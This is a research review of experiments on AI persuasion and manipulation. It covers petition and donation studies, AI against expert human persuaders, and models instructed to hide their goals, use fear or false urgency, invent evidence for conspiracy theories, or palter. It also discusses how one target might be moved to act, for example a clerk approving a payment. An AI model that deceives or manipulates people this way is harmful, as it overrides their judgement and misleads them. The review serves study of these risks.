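# Can a Persuasive AI Manipulate a Person into a Chosen Action? The Effects of Access, Time and Observation

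## What counts as manipulating someone into an action

Conversational AI systems affect the world partly through the people who read their messages. Suppose a system can act only in this way, because it has a chat window but no access to money, machinery or computer accounts. Its goal, or the goal of whoever directs it, is to get one person to take one action, such as signing a petition, making a payment, approving a software change or handing over a password. Can messages alone get the person to do it, and how reliably?

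The persuader is the party trying to bring about a belief or an action, and the target is the person it is trying to influence. Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication, honest or not. Much of the research on AI persuasion concerns politics and charitable giving, where a persuader gains by moving a few people in a hundred and hardly cares which ones. Getting a particular accountant to release a particular payment is a different problem, so evidence about groups needs some care when applied to it.

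### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) adapt a widely shared vocabulary from philosophy to language models. They treat influence as the broadest term, covering exploitation, coercion and persuasion, and then distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the target's reasoning. Suppose a persuader wants an accounts clerk to approve an invoice. Showing the clerk the signed contract and the delivery note is rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the clerk can check and reject. Forging the delivery note is deception, a form of manipulation that plants a false belief. A persuader can also manipulate the clerk without lying. If the clerk's predecessor really did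 lose the job over a late payment, the persuader could keep bringing this up until the clerk is too frightened to check the invoice.

Coercion leaves the clerk's reasoning intact but changes the options, for example through a threat to send the clerk's private photographs to their family unless they approve the invoice. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion as constraining a person's options until only one rational course remains. Exploitation means taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Nudging, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, alters the setting of a choice, for example by having "approve" already ticked on a form. A system confined to text cannot use force, but it can make threats and arrange the choices it presents. El-Sayed and colleagues include both threats and default options in their list of ways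 in which AI systems persuade, so the categories overlap when a system acts only through text.

Whether someone was manipulated is a separate question from whether the result is good or bad. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, which is damage to a person's ability to decide, from harm in the outcome. Honest reasons can lead someone to feed a child a nutritious meal that the child is allergic to. A friend's manipulation might keep someone from going back to an abusive partner.

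### Where the boundary is disputed

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Philosophers have not drawn a clear line either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated 2026) lists ten tactics that someone might try once honest reasons have failed, including charm, guilt trips, nagging and threats to sulk. It then reviews attempts to say what the tactics have in common.

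One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover little besides subliminal messages, if those worked. It would exclude guilt trips, which give the target something to think about. Another proposal is that manipulation is trickery. The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Examples include a false belief, a groundless fear, or too much attention to a minor detail. Yet nagging and sulking need not trick anybody, so other writers define some manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In 2025 Noggle tried to join the two ideas by arguing that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives the target a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets the target to act against their own better judgement, like a parent who buys a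 child a phone only to end the nagging. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, denies that manipulation has a sharp boundary. He sees clear cases and a range of others that resemble them to varying degrees.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone decides. Detection matters on this view because people who learn that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account when deciding. The definition has trouble with visible nagging and open guilt trips. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment, but that is hard to believe in the example of the parent and the phone, where the parent sees the whole strategy and gives in anyway. In their reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous,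 so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim.

Susser and colleagues require that the manipulator act intentionally, but it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative AI outputs only by their likely effects and how they produce them.

These disagreements change how one reads an experiment. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, describe petition studies in which models were instructed to get participants to sign without revealing that aim. One version had the model supply relevant facts and expert findings, which is rational persuasion on the 2024 definition. But Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, say that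 rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, so the same conversation would not qualify because the model hid its aim.

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether persuasion succeeds more often when a model uses manipulative tactics. In their nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read static information cards. Some prompts told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Others gave it a covert goal and told it not to deceive. In the public-policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic under the manipulative prompt, compared with 8.8% under the prompt that forbade deception. The researchers found no significant difference between the two prompts in how many people changed their beliefs or agreed to sign a petition. We therefore can't infer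 much about how many people gave way from how often the model used these tactics, or tell from the number who gave way whether the model bypassed their reasoning.

Even the count of tactics is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers had another language model label the replies. Its labels matched the judgments of outside experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but agreement with human raters fell to 57.3% on a set built around borderline cases.

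### How researchers measure an effect

To measure how a conversation changed people's actions, researchers need to estimate what those people would have done without it, so they compare groups. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a persuasive conversation with an AI about a real UK petition or to a control conversation with an AI on a neutral topic such as recycling. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including sympathy for the cause and a general readiness to sign things. Because both groups talked to an AI, the novelty of doing so cannot explain a difference between them. Participants could then sign the petition, and the researchers counted only those who entered a name and email address on the petition site and finished the process.

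The effect is the difference between the groups in percentage points (pp). If 10% of the control group and 30% of the persuaded group sign a petition, the effect is 20 pp. The effects in the two petition experiments were 12.8 pp and 19.7 pp.

That is a behaviour effect, meaning a change in what people do. An attitude effect is a change in what they say they think, which Hackenburg and colleagues measured separately, using seven-point ratings of support before and after the conversation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which conversations with AI moved opinions by about ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. He compares this to a mild dislike of beer softening into indifference. Attitude scales are easy to misread, and a ten-point shift does not mean that one person in ten took any action.

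The measured effect of an AI also depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided cards, so their results compare a conversation with one-sided written material, and the more persuasive the cards are, the smaller the AI's effect looks. On health questions, the cards took the form of reviews by other users, and they strengthened people's existing leanings more often than the model did when it was not instructed to manipulate.

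Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which cannot be converted to or from percentage-point differences without the control group's starting rate. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A rise from 10% to 30% takes the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, an odds ratio of about 3.9. A rise from 50% to 70% is also 20 pp, but its odds ratio is about 2.3.

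### Moving a group and moving one person

An effect of 20 percentage points on signing means about one extra signature for every five conversations. That is a lot for a campaign, because ten thousand conversations would bring in about two thousand extra signatures, and the campaign has no reason to care whose they are.

Now suppose the persuader needs one particular person to sign. If 30% of people sign after the conversation, and we know of nothing that sets this person apart, the attempt has a 70% chance of failing. We couldn't work this out from the 20 pp effect alone. A rise from 75% to 95% would be the same size, but the persuader would be almost certain to succeed, mostly because the target was likely to sign anyway. The relevant measure of control over one person is the chance that they act after the conversation. The effect is how much the persuader added to that chance.

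An average effect also doesn't show whose behavior changed. An effect of 20 pp could mean that every participant became somewhat more likely to sign, or that a fifth of them switched from a firm no to a firm yes and the rest were unaffected. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because each person is in only one group. But if everyone has a settled response to each condition, and 10% sign without the conversation and 30% sign with it, then the conversation turned between 20% and 30% of people into signers. The share would be 30% only if the conversation also put off everyone who would have signed unprompted.

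A persuader who could identify persuadable people beforehand would do much better with them than the average suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the average probably overstates the persuader's chances with an indifferent or hostile target. They also describe the acts they measured as relatively undemanding, and signing is a much smaller step than revealing a password.

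In an intermediate case, a persuader needs any one of several people, such as any of ten clerks who can approve a payment. Suppose that none of them would do it unprompted and that each has a 20% chance of giving way, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so persuasion that usually fails with each clerk would probably still get the payment approved.

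### Access, time and observation

Greater skill might take a persuader from one extra signature in five conversations to something like control. At the extreme, this skill would be superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability well beyond that of the most persuasive humans. Much also depends on the circumstances of the attempt.

Access has two parts. One is reach, the ability to contact the target and hold their attention. The researchers in the petition experiments had reach from the start because they paid people to sit through the conversation, and they suspect that outside a survey the main obstacle is getting people to engage at all. Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the effect of digital content on a population depends on both how many people see it and how far it moves each of them. When the accountant is the only target,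 a message they never open has no effect.

The other part of access is information about the target. The persuader may have only public information, which a stranger can learn or infer from posts and profiles. In the limiting case, full information, the persuader knows the target's beliefs, motives, history and likely responses. According to Susser and colleagues, this might matter because, besides the errors of judgement common to everyone, each person has particular fears, hopes and money troubles, and someone who knows these can choose what to say and when. Fitting a message to the individual is called personalisation. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself, since good advice is also personal, but they expect it to make manipulative tactics more effective.

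Time covers both how long the contact lasts and how long the effect lasts. Conversations in the petition experiments lasted seven minutes on average. El-Sayed and colleagues worry about much longer contact, in which a system could influence someone in steps too small to notice. How long the effect must last depends on the act. Someone signing a petition has to stay persuaded for only a minute or so, but if a plan depends on someone keeping a secret, they have to stay persuaded for as long as it must be kept.

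Observation is the chance for the target or a third party to recognise an influence attempt. The target may notice the attempt and still give in, as people do to nagging. An alarm occurs when someone recognises the attempt and acts to stop it. That person can be an outsider, such as a bank employee who holds a transfer that the customer still believes in. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that no human reviews most conversations between people and AI systems, which makes outside alarm less likely. How much an alarm hurts the persuader's chances depends on the aim. A petition campaign can survive a participant who sees through the pitch and closes the chat window. Someone trying to manipulate ten clerks in turn is at greater risk, because any clerk who recognises the attempt can warn the other nine.

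## How a conversation with an AI changes opinions

The petition experiments counted signatures, but most research on AI persuasion measures changes in stated opinions, usually in percentage points on a 0–100 agreement scale. These are called "points" below to distinguish them from percentages of people.

### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. In Studies 1 to 3, participants rated one of ten positions on UK policy, such as raising the state pension age or keeping the monarchy. Software then paired them at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person. They could leave after two exchanges, but the median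 conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders in Study 1 included 132 laypeople from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. To find persuasive laypeople, the researchers also ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, all semi-finalists or better at major international competitions. The debaters chose the ten issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. For Study 2, 43 of them came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the participant's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Study 3 brought in 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the groups except the ordinary laypeople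 competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points in each study. Coaching added about one point to the debaters' effect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of these ratings came right after the conversation. The effects of both AI and human persuaders shrank considerably over the following months.

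A group average could hide a few people who are as good as the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in Studies 1 and 2. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, 4 points below the AI's. Their statistical model pulls extreme individual results towards the group average. This makes sense when each person has held only a couple of dozen conversations, but it could also hide an unusually good persuader. When they removed that adjustment, no more people did better than the AI than chance would produce.

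Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various human groups. That's a large advantage for a campaign, but someone trying to persuade one particular opponent would still fail about half the time, even though success here meant only stating support in a survey.

The comparison was also too narrow to show that AI is more persuasive than humans in general. Everyone communicated by text. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written replies, so the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared passages. The persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for an answer, and they were strangers to the people they were persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might a friend or doctor the participant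 already trusts.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with a different human benchmark, the short campaign video, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Conversations with AI raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The AI had much more time to make its case than the video did, so the result is weak evidence of which is more persuasive per minute of attention.

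### Length, speed and the number of claims

In Study 1 of the debater experiments, an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI began almost instantly and wrote 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues think this difference in output explains most of the AI's lead. A longer reply can include more facts, which give the participant more reasons to change their mind. They count the checkable factual claims in a conversation, a measure they call claim density, and the unconstrained AI averaged about 37.

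To test the idea, the researchers slowed the AI down in Study 2. One group of participants talked with models that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote messages averaging about 51 words. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the running average matched the debaters'. Claim density fell to about 12, and the effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points. This eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −1.7 to +1.6.

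The researchers randomly assigned participants to the fast or slow AI, so we can be fairly confident that length and speed together caused the drop. Conversations with the slow AI averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 6.5 for the fast one, so people didn't lose interest in it early.

There is weaker evidence that length and speed affect persuasion by changing the number of claims the AI makes. Participants rated the slow AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, as one would expect if information changed their opinions. But they also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, by 6 or 7 points each. Shorter messages leave less room for facts, for explaining them, and for answering what the participant just said.

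Hackenburg and colleagues also found that differences in average claim density account for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the human and AI conditions. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining gap between AI and human persuaders was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, they compared only a handful of conditions and did not assign the number of claims at random. A curious participant who asks a lot of questions will draw out more claims and may also be easier to persuade.

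The tie between the slow AI and the coached debaters is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slow AI made about 12. The fast AI made roughly three times as many claims as the slow AI, and its persuasive effect was 4.2 points larger. If the same proportional increase in claims had the same effect for every persuader, the slow AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, well outside the confidence interval. Perhaps the debaters picked better facts, or persuaded partly by reasoning, which a count of facts doesn't measure. A cleaner experiment would vary the number of claims while keeping message length and delay the same.

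An earlier and much larger project pointed to the same mechanism. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. A basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, while others told it, for example, to tell stories or to appeal to the participant's moral values (moral reframing). The most effective prompt told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw out a voter's own experiences, did worse than the basic prompt.

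The prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade better, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The strength of this relationship is very uncertain because there were only eight prompts to compare. The correlation averaged 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. In the later study, the fast AI made 25 more claims than the slow one. At 0.3 points per claim, the difference in persuasion would have been 7.5 points, but it was 4.2, so extra claims probably add less once a conversation already contains many.

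When Chen and colleagues tried the same fact-focused prompt on other models, it didn't make them more persuasive overall. On immigration, it raised support by 19.6 pp, compared with 21.0 pp for a plain instruction to persuade, a difference well within the margin of error. It made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, reducing its effect across two issues from 17.1 pp to 12.7 pp. These results don't refute the claim-density explanation, because a model may already include plenty of facts when told only to persuade. But asking a model for more information is not a dependable way to make it more persuasive.

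### Model size, training and the cost in accuracy

The *Levers* experiments also tested whether bigger models, measured by the computing power used in their initial training, are more persuasive. Across all models, ten times as much computing power was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasive effect. In the version that *Science* published in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared this with the 10.6 points that frontier models already achieved. If the trend continued, even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add less than a third to that effect.

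Among commercial models, there was no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, both of which are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, its effect was also 3.5 points larger than that of the August 2024 release, although the two are supposedly the same size. The two releases differed in their post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model responds.

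Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. A reward model worked better. This second AI system was trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open models, which anyone can download and modify. The effect of one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points.

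The researchers conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That seems right in general, but in this case the small model only wrote the messages, and the reward model that selected which ones to send was a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Automated fact-checking, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims across the three experiments as accurate. With the fact-focused prompt, only 62% of the claims from the March 2025 release of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The more persuasive release of GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive options shifted opinions by 15.9 points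 on average and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

The researchers found little sign that the false claims were what persuaded people. When they told one model to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect did not increase. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model producing more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to less reliable ones.

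### Arguing for something false

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether it is harder to persuade people of falsehoods. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. Each then talked with a model that was told to argue either for or against the theory and was allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

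Their first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theories and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against them, a difference that could be due to chance. Standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards, raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The experiment had no control group, so these figures compare belief before and after the conversation. However, earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated.

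The true and false cases changed opinions by the same amount on average, but the true case produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of the participants who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false case more often made people modestly more suspicious than it convinced them. This difference may not matter to a campaign, but it matters to anyone whose plan depends on convincing one person.

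In a third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing against the theories stayed at 11.0 points, while its effect when arguing for them dropped to 4.6. Part of the drop came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. In the conversations where it did try, its effect was about 64% of standard GPT-4o's in the previous experiment. That percentage is approximate because the two experiments used separate samples with different average ages.

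A model can evidently mislead people without saying much that is false. When standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories without the accuracy instruction, even the most accurate quarter of its conversations raised belief by 11.5 points. A model can mention a suspicious coincidence, leave out the ordinary explanation and let the participant draw the conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

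The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. Claude had the largest effect of the three, even though a smaller share of its supporting claims were false (41%, against more than 80% for the other two). GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince. So a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of instruction, but the other three models didn't resist it.

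Correction worked well. After the conversations in favour of a theory, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information. A new copy of GPT-4o, given the whole transcript, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, leaving people about 6 points more sceptical than they had been at the start. But the conditions were nearly ideal, because the correction came within minutes and drew on a full record of what the participant had been told. People who are misled in ordinary life rarely get such a correction.

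Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 pp. Among those who heard the case for it, the proportion rose by less than 9 pp with both Claude and Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. Participants' private opinions had changed about equally in both directions, but participants were apparently more careful about repeating a conspiracy theory in public.

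### Attention outside a paid study

The main objection to all these experiments is that the researchers paid participants for their attention, as in the petition studies. Participants in the 2026 experiments received about £12 an hour.

Hackenburg and colleagues reply that people in the *Levers* experiments stayed longer than they had to. Participants could collect their fixed fee after two exchanges, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The 2026 paper adds that hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange texts with voters.

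The reply is good evidence that people find these conversations engaging once they start. We can't tell from it how many people would start one, because everyone in the experiments had already signed up for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on what AI persuasion can do in practice.

Inattention would reduce the effect of human persuaders too, so the objection does less to weaken the finding that AI outperforms them. It may still weaken it somewhat, because the AI's lead depended on messages more than five times as long as a debater's, and an impatient reader who skims them would miss many of their facts. Some of the effect would probably survive a shorter encounter. In the *Levers* experiments, a single 200-word message written by an AI moved people by 6 or 7 points, about two-thirds as far as a conversation with the same model did, although the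 researchers had paid people to read the message.

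## From changed opinions to actions

A persuader who needs an accountant to release a payment gains nothing if the accountant agrees that paying would be reasonable but does not pay. Psychologists have studied the link between opinion and action for about ninety years, often through everyday behaviour such as exercise and diet, and have found that people frequently do not act on their opinions.

### Why people don't do what they mean to do

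Psychologists usually place an intention between an opinion and an act. Thinking that exercise is good for you is an attitude, and deciding to go running on Saturday is an intention. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combined six meta-analyses, each pooling the results of many studies. Attitudes had an average correlation of 0.30 with later behaviour, and intentions had one of 0.42. Squaring these correlations shows that attitudes accounted for about 9% of the variation in what people did and intentions for about 18%. Both relationships weakened when the researchers allowed for past behaviour, since many people who think well of exercise already exercise.

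We can't tell from these correlations what happens when someone changes another person's intentions. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collects 47 experiments in which a treatment left a randomly chosen group with stronger intentions than a comparison group. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people typically differ from one another) and behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%.

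According to Conner and Norman, treatments in that meta-analysis that strengthened intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57. But in 15 other experiments that they describe from it, the treatment hardly changed intentions, and behaviour still rose by 0.20. So a treatment can apparently change what people do without changing what they say they intend.

Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, trace most of the mismatch between intention and action to "inclined abstainers", people who mean to act but don't. Some of them forget. In one experiment they cite, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do what they had intended after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when something else was competing for their attention. Others miss the opportunity, skip a necessary earlier step, or have second thoughts when the moment comes. Intentions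 are more likely to lead to action when the act is easy and the intention remains stable until then.

A persuader in a live conversation can remove several of these obstacles by asking for the action immediately and making it easy. The petition experiments did roughly this, presenting the form minutes after the AI had made its case.

### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the two petition experiments in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults in total. Each experiment used eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and pig welfare.

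Besides the 12.8 pp rise in signing, the first experiment measured three other acts that would benefit the organisation behind the petition. Participants could give it part of a bonus they had earned in the study, and those who had talked with a persuasive AI gave about 8 pence more on average, or 4.9% of the bonus. Participants could also click a button up to 100 times, raising 3 pence with each click, and this group made 2.3 more clicks. That increase depended heavily on one petition, about child poverty, and was not statistically significant without it. The group was also 11.3 pp more likely to leave the money with the organisation when offered the chance to move it to another charity.

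The researchers had told the models to get signatures, so any extra donations and clicks were side effects. Comparing the three therefore isn't a fair test of whether persuasion weakens as the act takes more money or effort.

In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies for getting people to act. One gave people a lot of evidence about the issue itself, the approach that had changed opinions most in earlier research. Another gave evidence that a single signature or donation makes a difference. In three others, the model stirred up empathy and outrage, asked people to imagine regretting that they had done nothing, or described them as the kind of person who acts on their values. With "implementation intentions", it helped people plan when, where and how they would act. With "commitment escalation", it led them from agreeing with a general value to making a specific promise.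 In the last, the model received descriptions of the other seven strategies and chose among them.

All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy had the largest effect, at 23.7 percentage points (pp), followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 pp and commitment escalation at 20.6 pp. Facts about the issue had the smallest effect, at 16.2 pp. The researchers could be confident that the strategies differed somewhat in effect, but with only about 1,000 people assigned to each one, the combined strategy's 2.5 pp lead over implementation intentions could easily be due to chance.

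The choice of strategy mattered surprisingly little. The worst of the eight strategies had about two-thirds of the effect of the best. In the first experiment, models given a persuasion prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200 raised signing by about 13 pp, compared with 12 pp for facts about the issue. Perhaps most of the effect came from having an attentive partner spend several minutes on the petition and try to get a signature, which happened in every persuasion conversation. The control group talked about something unrelated and then saw the same form, so the experiments can't separate the effect of good persuasion from the effect of being asked at length. A control conversation in which the AI described the petition neutrally and asked once for a signature would help separate the two.

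The larger overall effect in the second experiment, 19.7 pp, is also hard to interpret. Better strategies can explain at most part of the increase, because both experiments used the prompt about the issue and its effect rose from about 12 pp to about 16 pp. The second experiment also used several newer models, two different petitions and a new sample of people, any of which could have contributed.

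### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation distinguishable from zero between how much a version of the conversation changed people's opinions and how much it increased signing. If changing someone's opinion were what made them sign, the versions that changed opinions most should also have produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, made by combining five models with three kinds of prompt. Across these, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

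Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With so few data points, a standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The second range includes the correlation of 0.57 from the older research on intentions. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, which left little variation for opinion change to explain.

The direct comparisons between prompts are more convincing, because each involved thousands of randomly assigned people. In the first experiment, facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts, but the two had almost the same effect on signing. In the second, facts changed opinions more than any other strategy but increased signing the least. Some of the other strategies had no detectable effect on opinions, although every one of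 them raised signing by at least 16 percentage points.

Participants' own reports of how much they learned fit the same pattern. Opinions moved further in versions of the conversation where people said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. So the link between information and persuasion, including the evidence on claim density, explains much of the AI's advantage in changing opinions but may explain little of its ability to get people to act.

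This may be compatible with the older finding that stronger intentions lead to more action, because the petition experiments didn't measure intentions. A person can come to think much better of a campaign for voting reform without deciding to do anything about it. The older experiments also used treatments that varied widely in kind and strength, which made it easier for effects on intentions and behaviour to rise and fall together, while the petition experiments mostly compared variations on one short chat.

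A more concrete explanation is people's prior support for the petition. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported it beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Political scientists similarly distinguish between persuading voters, which means changing their minds, and mobilising them, which means getting those who already agree to act.

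Suppose one participant rates a petition 2 out of 7 before the conversation and 4 afterwards. That's a big change of opinion, but people who are lukewarm about a petition don't usually sign it. Another participant's rating stays at 6, but the conversation gives them a reason to sign now instead of never getting round to it. An opinion survey would record a success with the first participant and a failure with the second, and a count of signatures would show the opposite.

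The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions looked fixed only because they had little room to move up a seven-point scale, and concluded that this couldn't explain the pattern. However, the analysis was exploratory, and support for a cause was not randomly assigned. Supporters may differ from other participants in ways that also make them easier to move to action, such as being more used to signing petitions.

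A persuader with one target is therefore most likely to succeed in a short conversation if the target already half wants to act. An accountant has no existing goodwill that would make them want to pay a stranger's invoice, but they may well have other motives that a persuader could use, such as wanting to clear their backlog or please their manager.

### Giving money away

The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so they couldn't show whether AI is better than humans at getting people to act. A fourth study in the debater experiments made this comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, usually for about ten minutes, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A control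 group talked with an AI about a non-political topic.

The effects are again in percentage points, but here a point is one per cent of the bonus, or a penny per person. On average, people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is fairly uncertain, because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The direct comparison is more precise. People who talked with the AI gave 14.7 pence more than people who talked with a canvasser (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

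The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Even if each of these additional donors had given the full £1, they would account for only 6 pence of the AI's 14.7 pence lead. Most of the lead therefore came from larger gifts, many of them presumably from people who would also have given something to a canvasser. The 6-point difference is more relevant to a persuader who needs one person to do something they would otherwise refuse to do.

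The AI did much better here than in the first petition experiment, where its conversations increased donations by only 4.9% of the bonus, probably in part because it was now asking for money directly. The researchers had also told it to explain what individual donations achieve, and Save the Children is a familiar charity that the canvassing firm had represented for years.

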